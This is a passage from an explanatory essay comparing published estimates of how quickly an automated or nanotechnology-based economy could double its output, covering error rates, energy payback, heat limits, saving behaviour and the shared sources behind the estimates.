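Friction affects speed as well as feasibility. If moving parts waste too much energy, engineers can run them more slowly, and the desktop factory can tolerate a large slowdown. The margin for errors is smaller. Freitas and Merkle describe a minimal replicator from *Nanosystems* with about 20 million atoms, which could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation and any error ruins a copy, 82% of the copies would work. At one error in ten million, only 14% would work, and the population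 would take 5.5 replication times to double. For a machine with a billion atoms, only one copy in 22,000 would work even at the lower error rate.

These calculations are too strict, since a good design could tolerate some misplaced atoms and a factory could discard faulty parts before using them. They still show why reliability matters more than arm speed. A tenfold increase in the error rate can stop copying altogether, while an arm that is ten times slower makes copying at most ten times slower.

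The National Research Council, which advises Congress on science, took a cautious view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the US nanotechnology programme. The review found that molecular manufacturing would need very few errors, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects, and noted that supporters had offered technical arguments for all three. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the review also concluded that the reliability of future systems modelled on engineered biology was very difficult to predict.

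How energy-efficient manufacturing needs to be depends on the product. Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that a system not designed to save energy would use about 100 MJ per kilogram, compared with 76 MJ for aluminium today. Assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 MJ (28 kilowatt-hours) would cost about $3. This cost per kilogram would hardly matter for a computer, but it would make a building very expensive.

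### What researchers have built atom by atom

Researchers can already move single atoms. Rintamaki's review of experiments up to early 2024 begins with 1990, when IBM scientists spelled out the company's logo with 35 xenon atoms at 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2003, a Japanese group working at −195 °C used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important results in the field because mechanical force alone drove the reaction.

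The National Research Council described a 2004 experiment in which Australian scientists inserted single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The council saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at this scale, but it saw "a vast gulf" between such experiments and mass production. It estimated that industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years (the mid-2040s) if the smallest features that factories can make kept halving in size every five years.

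Building a machine takes much more than moving atoms on a surface. Rintamaki lists the remaining steps as building a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and finally an object large enough to see. As of 2024, nobody had built a motor by positioning molecules mechanically. A 2008 theoretical study had described a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but no published experiment had directly followed it up. Rintamaki concludes that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, though the machines would perhaps be slower and weaker than Drexler claimed.

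The speed of today's experiments is a poor guide to the speed of a finished factory. At an illustrative rate of one atom a minute, a microscope would need 1,900 years to build Drexler's billion-atom machine. But a microscope has to move components millions of times larger than the atoms it places. Freitas and Merkle explain that an early goal would be to build arms closer in size to the parts they handle. Building the first such arm is the difficult step.

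### Power for a molecular factory

If building a kilogram of factory took 100 MJ, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would use about 28 kW, as much as ten electric kettles. *Nanosystems* claims that a cooling system could remove 100 kW from a single cubic centimetre, so heat inside the factory need not limit how fast it copies itself. But an economy of such factories would also have to reproduce its power supply.

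Suppose the factory makes Binder's thin solar film, which weighs 0.1 kg and produces an average of 40 watts per square metre. To run continuously, the factory needs 700 square metres of film, or 70 kg. It can copy itself in an hour but takes almost three days to make this much film. The film's energy payback time therefore limits growth, and making the factory faster would hardly help.

| Energy to make 1 kg | What the figure represents | Payback time of the film | Shortest doubling time |
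|---|---|---|---|
| 33 MJ | Minimum for making diamond from carbon dioxide | 23 hours | 16 hours |
| 100 MJ | Drexler's estimate without special efforts to save energy | 2.9 days | 2 days |
| 3,800–15,000 MJ | An early assembler design by Merkle and Freitas | 3.6–14 months | 2.5–10 months |

The last row uses Freitas and Merkle's figure for their own first-generation design, which they call very inefficient. An early molecular factory might therefore double no faster than the redesigned conventional economy described earlier, even if its arms worked perfectly.

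Drexler also thought that nearly reversible processes might one day waste as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram. This figure leaves out the energy stored in the molecules the factory receives. An economy that made those molecules from carbon dioxide would still have to supply about 33 MJ for each kilogram of diamond, so the lower waste would not shorten the doubling time to minutes.

The table assumes that factories stand next to the film and work only while it delivers power. Binder points out that a molecular economy would gain much less if it needed electricity at night or far away, because its batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds as ordinary ones and its cables on the same laws of conduction. Binder expects such a system to double in weeks, like the conventional solar design with storage and long transmission lines. Binder could not rule out a doubling time of several days if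 everything happened locally.

### How heat would slow mass replication

Freitas analysed an extreme case in which replicators turn all living matter on Earth into copies of themselves. This matter would supply both their carbon and their energy, so they would not have to build solar panels. But Freitas found that if they released 100 MJ of heat per kilogram, they would need about 20 months to finish without warming the Earth's surface by more than 4 °C.

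Starting from one, replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds could reach 50 million tonnes within hours, before heat slowed their growth. If they then had to keep the average surface temperature below 27 °C, they could add only a fixed amount of mass each day, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

The same limit would apply to a machine economy that ran on nuclear power or fuel. By Freitas's formula, 4 °C of warming corresponds to about 10,000 terawatts of extra heat, more than 500 times the world's present energy use. Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that panels would collect.

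Scarce elements could slow replication earlier. Freitas compared the composition of several molecular machine designs with that of living things and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need, and waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower, lengthening a 100-second replication time to more than an hour. Designers could probably reduce the need for some other scarce elements, including nitrogen and phosphorus.

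### The claim that doubling could take days or weeks

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar describe nanotechnology as the last of three stages of industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines build a wide range of products. Davidson and Hadshar expect the last stage because smaller machines are faster, which gives engineers a reason to keep shrinking them.

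Their estimate of days or weeks is based on the fruit flies and rats discussed earlier, not on Drexler's calculations, and is much longer than the hour given in *Nanosystems*. The solar film separately gives some support for a doubling time of days rather than hours, at least for an economy that runs on sunlight.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that technology could improve fast enough to reach such speeds before the Earth ran out of room. They estimate from past cost reductions in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The doubling time would fall to about a day after roughly 26 doublings, which would take less than six years in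 total.

But 26 doublings means growth by a factor of more than 60 million. A small stock of robots could grow that much, but today's whole economy could not, because sunlight could supply only about 12 doublings of energy use. After 12 doublings at the same rate of improvement, the doubling time would fall from a year to about three weeks.

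## The first doubling, starting from today's economy

The doubling times so far are for economies that already have the right equipment. Today's economy makes far less machinery and metal than the fastest-growing mix requires, and much of its capital is in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which can't produce steel or motors. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of production to take several years, even if full automation arrived today.

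### An automated sector that starts from nothing

Binder's simplest model of the transition divides the economy in two. The existing economy keeps producing a constant output Y and sends a share f of it each year to a new, fully automated sector. That sector starts with no capital, reinvests everything it makes, and grows at the maximum rate g. Its capital K therefore changes by:

dK/dt = gK + fY

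The solution is K = (fY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1). Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If v is the capital-to-output ratio, this happens when K = vY, which takes:

t = ln(1 + gv/f)/g

About 13% of US output goes into structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for f, because most of the rest is consumer goods and services that an automated sector couldn't use. At 13% the economy doubles in about five years, and at 0.1% in about twelve.

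The formula comes close to both results with g = 0.6 and v = 3.2 years, the ratio for all US fixed assets. The table also shows slower and faster rates.

| Maximum growth rate (per year) | 13% of output invested | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.1 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 | 4.6 years | 8.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.0 | 3.2 years | 5.8 years | 8.1 years |

The starting share has a weak effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. Halving the share halves the size of the automated sector at every date, so the sector needs roughly one more doubling, which takes 1.2 years at a growth rate of 0.6 per year. Cutting the share from 13% to 0.1% adds about seven doublings, or about eight years.

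The automated sector builds most of its new capital itself. At 13%, outside investment adds up to 0.6 years' worth of output over the 4.6 years, while the sector ends up with capital worth 3.2 years of output. At 0.1%, or about $29 billion a year, the sector builds more than 99% of its own capital.

Later doublings are faster because the automated sector makes up a growing share of the total. In the 13% case, the second doubling takes 1.8 years and the third takes 1.4.

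The model overestimates growth by holding the existing economy's output constant, even though putting all 13% into automation would leave nothing to replace worn-out roads and factories. But the ratio of 3.2 years is probably too high for the automated sector, since it includes housing. A sector that can grow at 0.6 a year needs capital equal to only about 1.7 years of its net output, which would shorten the first doubling from 4.6 years to 3.6.

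### The transition sector by sector

The simple model also assumes that any dollar of investment can buy the right machines. Binder drops this assumption in a second model, which uses the 2017 input-output tables grouped into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to build new capacity. If z lists the sectors' installed capacities, x their outputs and c what people consume, the plan must satisfy two conditions at every moment:

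x ≤ z

K × dz/dt ≤ x − Ax − Dz − c

Here A, K and D are the tables for inputs, capital and replacements from the balanced-growth equation. Under the first condition, no sector can produce more than its equipment allows. Under the second, new capital can use only what remains after inputs, replacements and consumption. The planner can leave a plant idle, and aims to end the period with the largest possible economy that has the fastest-growing mix of industries.

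Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, and every industry keeps its present methods except that robots and AI replace its workers. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Construction takes longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

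| Scenario | Energy production doubles after | Quadruples after | Reaches eight times today's level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| With robots and computing, current utilisation | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| With robots and computing, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

By the third doubling, energy production is growing at close to its maximum rate, and the cost of robots again makes little difference. The emergency case has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year, compared with the 16,000 humanoids that factories made in 2025.

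These results leave out construction time. Including an average construction lag of about four to six months raises the 2.4 years to roughly four, which is the basis for Binder's main estimate. Binder expects electricity generation to double again two years later.

Reusing existing buildings and machines would help little. Binder lets the planner demolish capital and recover its materials, but this saves a few months at most, even if almost nothing is wasted. People are still using most of the capital, and spare capital such as houses is of little use in industries such as steelmaking.

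The four-year figure optimistically assumes that a planner knows which industries will be needed and starts expanding them on the first day, with automation that already works everywhere. Real investors would have to learn from prices which industries to expand. Binder expects them to bid up machinery prices and construction wages, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and factories might hire more people. The model could also miss a chip shortage because its 71 sectors are so broad.

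Another weakness of the model is that it expands today's mix of power plants, which burn a lot of fossil fuel. Since energy is already the slowest sector, building solar or nuclear plants instead would probably lengthen the first doubling. But the economy may have shifted partly towards robots and machine tools before full automation arrives, which would shorten the first doubling.

### How much people consume

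In the short run, saving more helps only up to a point. Binder caps the share of output that the economy may save and keeps consumption of every good at or above today's level. The table shows how long energy production takes to double at emergency utilisation.

| Maximum saving rate | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
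| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% has almost no effect because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Consumption can't grow immediately, since several sectors already sell consumers everything they can spare. Without lags, energy production can still double in about three years if consumption starts growing after a year.

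Once the economy has the right mix of industries, saving matters much more. Economists often estimate how much a society would choose to save with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It compares the return on investment with two reasons to consume now: people discount the future, and an extra dollar is worth less to them once they are richer. The resulting growth rate is:

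growth = (g − ρ)/η

Here g is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate ρ reflects impatience and the risk that people won't live to enjoy what they save. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar, and a higher η reduces that value further.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to the growth rates that include lags and costlier mining. With η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, the maximum growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.59 to 0.32, so the economy doubles in about 2.2 years. With machines running continuously, the rate falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and the economy doubles in 1.2 years.

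In the emergency case, a dollar invested for a year grows to $1.80. But people will consume 38% more next year, and they also discount the future, so a dollar next year is worth only 56 cents to them today. The $1.80 is therefore worth about a dollar today, and people have no reason to save more or less. At this point, they reinvest a little over half of the economy's net output.

The doubling time depends heavily on people's preferences. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times between 1.4 and 2.8 years in the emergency case. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues, which found an average η of 1.35. The discount rate is harder to estimate. People who thought they had a good chance of losing everything to war or another catastrophe might have a discount rate of 0.3, which would lengthen the doubling time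 to 3.6 years.

Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such unusual conditions, so doesn't apply the Ramsey rule to the transition itself. A military race could raise saving, while attractive new products could lower it.

### Whether anyone would buy so much

A common objection is that production can't keep doubling because people don't want that many goods. If machines also take everyone's jobs, most people couldn't afford the goods anyway.

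In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas models an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers lose their income and total demand falls to 200 items, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

In a numerical version, workers earn 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5%. Lower prices encourage everyone to buy a little more, but output still falls from 100 to 52 because most income now goes to owners, who spend little of it.

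This result depends on the owners' savings disappearing from the economy. When Imas adds investment, keeping output at 100 would require investing more than half of it, compared with 15% before automation. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. But a machine economy that could grow at 0.59 a year would offer them, and in the Ramsey calculation people reinvest just over half of output. Firms building more factories would buy most of the new machines, so growth wouldn't depend on consumers wanting far more goods.

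Imas also concludes that output would probably not shrink, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably act before demand collapsed, for example by giving everyone a share in a public investment fund. For the first few doublings, there is also plenty of unmet demand for ordinary goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, though people without wages would need another source of income.

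A subtler version of the objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that investment is attractive only if it eventually produces something its owners want. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell points out that one robot might turn into 100 in a year while the price of robots fell just as quickly. If people mainly wanted things that only humans can provide, such as live performances, their investment would then buy little more of those things at the end of the year than at the start. The Ramsey calculation leaves this out because it treats machines and consumption as the same good.

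### Who decides how much to reinvest

One reply is that owners and governments may want capital for reasons other than consumption. In the interview with Patel, Trammell mentions political or religious influence, exploring space and creating more happy beings. People who never feel they have enough capital would save the most, so over time they would own most of it. Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake, and notes that rich industrialists have often paid for libraries. However, a few exceptions could be enough if their wealth kept compounding.

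Rivalry could have the same effect. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries of equal size that can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore feel unable to choose slower growth, and firms competing for a market would face similar pressure. Binder argues that a ban in one country would move the factories elsewhere, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would also have to stop every other country.

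This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the decision belongs to governments and owners who care about their relative position, and that they can't make a lasting agreement. The second assumption is weakest at the start, while only a few countries make the most advanced chips and machine tools and could refuse to sell them.

Rivalry also doesn't always favour growth. A tank can't build another tank, so in the growth equation it counts as consumption. A country expecting a war in ten years would do best to build factories first, but one expecting an attack next year would need weapons immediately.

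Ordinary households might choose differently. If they controlled the income from the machines and consumed four-fifths of it, as people do with output today, an economy capable of growing at 0.59 a year would double only about every six years. Binder worries that households may not get this choice, because a government with automated factories and weapons would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

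## Why published estimates run from weeks to years

Published doubling times differ mostly because each author makes different assumptions about technology, saving and the starting point.

### Shulman's estimate from robot prices

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, gave his estimate in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He began by arguing that a $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year would earn back its price within months.

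Like Davidson and Hadshar, Shulman then raises his estimate of what factories cost, by about tenfold if the whole industrial system has to double in one year. He expects savings of similar size from mass production, better designs and AI that replaces engineers and managers. He therefore estimates a doubling time of less than a year at first and months later.

The result depends heavily on those savings. At today's costs, Shulman's method gives a doubling time of roughly a year. Suppose the robot does $300,000 of work a year, so that it pays for itself in two months. By the formula used earlier for robot fleets, the fleet would double in 8.5 months if factories account for a quarter of the robot's price, and in 1.3 years if they account for all of it. Cutting every cost tenfold shortens these times to two and a half months and five months.

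### Hanson's extrapolation from past eras

Robin Hanson's fastest estimate is based on past growth rather than on machines. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output since 2 million BC. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. The fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, shorter than the observed 15 years because the curve treats the shift from farming as unfinished. Before the hunting era, the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

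In each of these eras, output grew roughly 145 to 245 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

A second curve in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the industrial era into two smaller steps and gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past jump repeats. Between them, the two curves support anything from just over a week to four years. Hanson prefers the curve that gives about two weeks, but it did worse when he tested both using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century, while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold growth and the other predicted 35-fold.

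There are also very few past jumps to learn from, and figures for ancient output are mostly guesswork. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built a statistical model of long-run growth called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to informal argument.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimates the next doubling time at a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold. Dividing the 15-year doubling time he quotes there by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits a doubling time of 6.3 years instead.

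In the article, Hanson also proposes that the cause would be machines that can do most human work. He thinks that being able to build workers on demand could double or quadruple the growth rate. That alone would only cut the doubling time from 15 years to between four and eight, so the rest of the speedup would have to come from cheaper computers and faster innovation.

His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories can already double capital in a few weeks to a few months and that only a shortage of workers holds them back, so automation could let the economy double every month or so. He gives no source for this factory doubling time. Binder's payback times for single sectors, such as 29 days for machine tools, fall in that range, but each counts only the sector's own product.

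### The case for weekly doublings

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines replicate, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They also consider natural resource limits and argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

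The fastest doubling time the economy can reach depends heavily on resource limits. In Forethought's 2025 note, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock of machines. At that rate, going from one doubling a year to one a week takes about 17 doublings, but sunlight leaves the whole economy room for only about 12. If the growth rate doubled after every two doublings of the stock, the economy could reach weekly doublings after about 11, just within that limit.

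### The estimates on one scale

The table lists the main estimates from shortest to longest doubling time. Its bounds reflect either a single constraint or the limits of technology.

| Estimate | Doubling time | What doubles | Technology | Output reinvested | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1992) | Under 3 hours | Molecular factories | Molecular manufacturing | All | Maximum rate |
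| Davidson and MacAskill (2026) | About a week | Physical economy | Advanced replicators | Not given | Possible rate |
| Hanson (1998) | 1.3–2.3 weeks | World output | Not specified | Not given | Forecast, if growth jumps again |
| Davidson and Hadshar (2025) | Days or weeks | Robots | Limits of technology | All | Bound |
| Binder, Part 4 (2026) | 16 days | Solar power | Light, partly untried designs | All energy | Bound |
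| Feynman (2024) | 5 weeks | Small machine shops | Today's, at one-fifth size | All | Maximum rate, with some parts imported |
| Binder's sequel (2026) | 4–8 months | Whole economy | Known methods, chosen for speed | All | Maximum rate |
| Shulman (2023) | Under a year, then months | Robots and factories | Modest improvements | All, by implication | Forecast |
| Davidson and Hadshar (2025) | About a year | Robots and factories | Today's, run by AI | All | Forecast |
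| *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) | 9 months to 1.2 years | Whole economy | 2017 methods | All | Maximum rate |
| Hanson (2001) | 1.5 years | World output | Ever-cheaper computers | Part | Model result |
| NASA's lunar factory (1982) | 1–2 years | Factories | 1980 designs | All | Design target |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with consumption | 1.2–2.2 years | Whole economy | 2017 methods | Just over half | Illustration |
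| Potlogea and Ho (2025) | Under 2.6 years | World output | AI that replaces labour | Part | Simulation |
| Binder, first doubling (2026) | About 4 years | US energy production | 2017 methods | All above today's consumption | Maximum rate from today's economy |

Apart from Hanson's extrapolation, every estimate under four months either relies on new technology or covers only part of an economy.

### Changing one assumption at a time

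The baseline is Binder's estimate of 1.2 years, which assumes 2017 methods, emergency utilisation, full reinvestment, somewhat costlier mining and moderate construction lags. Each row below changes only one of these assumptions to show how much it matters.

| Change from the baseline | Doubling time | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Saving: people consume as the Ramsey rule suggests | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| Utilisation: plants keep their present hours | 1.5 years | 1.3 |
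| Utilisation: plants never stop | 9 months | 0.6 |
| Power: only nuclear, or only solar with batteries | 1.6–1.7 years | 1.3–1.5 |
| Recipes: known methods that suit robots | 5–11 months | 0.4–0.8 |
| Lags: none | 1 year | 0.8 |
| Lags: buildings take four years | 1.6 years | 1.4 |
| Machine size: everything one-fifth as long | 3 months | 0.2 |
| New technology: after 12 doublings of steady improvement | 4 weeks | 0.06 |

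Binder calculated the saving, utilisation and no-lag rows. The others are rough conversions, most of which apply the ratio between two published growth rates to the baseline. The power row also uses the one-sector lag equation with an average lag of three and a half months. The size row is an extreme case because it also applies the gain from small machine tools to buildings, furnaces and power plants.

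Ordinary choices about saving, running hours and power therefore each change the doubling time by less than a factor of two. Shortening it from a year to weeks takes much smaller machines, new technology or several other changes together.

### Which factors multiply

The effect of saving can be combined with almost any other, because consumption reduces whatever growth rate the machines allow. The effects of utilisation and recipes also multiply fairly well before lags are included, since higher utilisation raises output from existing equipment, while a different recipe changes which equipment an industry needs. Within recipes, Binder's sequel treats most gains as separate but counts extra labour per machine and older recipes only once.

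The effects of power source and production recipes on doubling time don't simply multiply. If new power plants are slow to generate as much energy as it took to build them, faster steel mills do little to shorten the doubling time. Switching to solar power lengthens the baseline doubling time by a factor of about 1.5, but in an economy already stripped of offices and canteens it lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 17, a factor of 2.4.

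Lags matter more as everything else speeds up. Continuous running, the best recipes and small machines would multiply the doubling time by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, or about 0.05 together, cutting it from 1.2 years to three weeks. But if the average lag stayed at three and a half months, doubling would take about two months. An estimate of weeks therefore has to assume faster construction as well as more productive machines.

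Machine size and new technology overlap too. Molecular manufacturing is partly a way to make machines smaller. The fall in costs in past industries already includes the effects of better management and methods.

### Economists who expect slow growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth, an effect similar to that of earlier general-purpose technologies. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Acemoglu (2024) for this view. Adding three points to 2% growth would double output in 14 years, about 12 times as long as the baseline estimate for a machine economy.

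Binder argues that such forecasts implicitly assume full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. Open Philanthropy's review supports this reading, because it found that growth models designed for the recent period of steady growth typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu disagree on the same point in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate about whether AI could raise growth at least tenfold for a decade. A tenfold increase would mean growth of roughly 20% a year, which doubles the economy in under four years. Clancy puts the chance at 10–20%, and Besiroglu puts it at 65%.

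Clancy is doubtful mainly because of tasks that machines can't do. In the model he uses, inventing a new technology requires completing every task on a long list. If machines do half the tasks instantly, progress only doubles in speed, and only if the displaced people move to the other half. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while the work gets 1% harder, growth stays at 2%, about the same as in the twentieth century. But Clancy accepts that growth would be self-reinforcing if machines could do everything. Besiroglu replies that growth would be slow only if a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more, couldn't be automated.

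None of this concerns how long a set of factories takes to copy itself. However, Clancy cautions that growth models may fail so far outside past experience, and that doubt could apply to replication estimates too.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, AI alignment and the pace of automation. Of these four, only production bottlenecks directly concern the replication rate. RAND's forecast is a clearer exception to Binder's argument because it allows for AI replacing workers completely and still predicts fairly slow growth.

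People who expect full automation to arrive late may still expect fast growth afterwards. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu expect human-level AI to take decades, but then expect the economy to double every year or two.

### Estimates that share data and advisers

The agreement around one year is weaker evidence than the number of estimates suggests, because Binder, Davidson and Hanson account for 10 of the 15 rows in the comparison table.

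Binder and Forethought also share the method of comparing a factory's output with its capital, an idea for which Forethought credits Constantin Arnscheidt and Binder. *The AI Industrial Explosion* builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and Adin Richards and acknowledges comments from Davidson. Both use capital figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, so an error in how the bureau values old machinery would affect both.

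Forethought's second method, based on robot prices, closely follows Shulman's and makes the same tenfold correction for factory costs. In the interview with Patel, Shulman says that his own work led to an earlier report by Davidson on AI progress, and that he advised on it. Shulman was then also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, Binder used to work there and now works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

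Because of these links, Forethought's and Binder's one-year estimates are closer to two versions of one calculation than to separate measurements. The links don't make the estimates wrong, and colleagues may catch each other's mistakes. Feynman's machine-shop estimate is a better check because its starting figure of one year comes from the price and weight of machine tools, though it covers only metalworking. Hanson thanks Feynman for comments on the growth-era paper, but the two researchers' estimates use unrelated evidence.

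### Disagreements about facts and about the question

Some estimates differ because they answer different questions. In replies to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder distinguishes between how fast the economy could grow starting from today's equipment and how fast it could grow with equipment chosen for growth. This distinction explains most of the gap between the estimates of four years and 1.2 years, which come from the same tables. The estimate of 16 days for a solar power system is also compatible with the estimate of a year for the whole economy, because the rest of the economy takes longer to copy and the one-year estimate assumes existing methods.

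Other disagreements concern facts. The most important one between economists and the authors in the table is whether machines can do every necessary task. Another is whether chip production can keep up. One reader thinks chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling even if they don't delay the first. Binder doubts this but has not studied the industry in detail.

The largest factual gap for the fastest estimates is how quickly machines get cheaper to build as their numbers grow. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on this for robots themselves. At the fast end of Forethought's range, each doubling of the stock of machines doubles the growth rate, so 12 doublings would cut the doubling time from 1.2 years to under three hours. At the slow end, the stock must double five times to double the growth rate, so the same 12 doublings would cut the doubling time only to just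 under three months.
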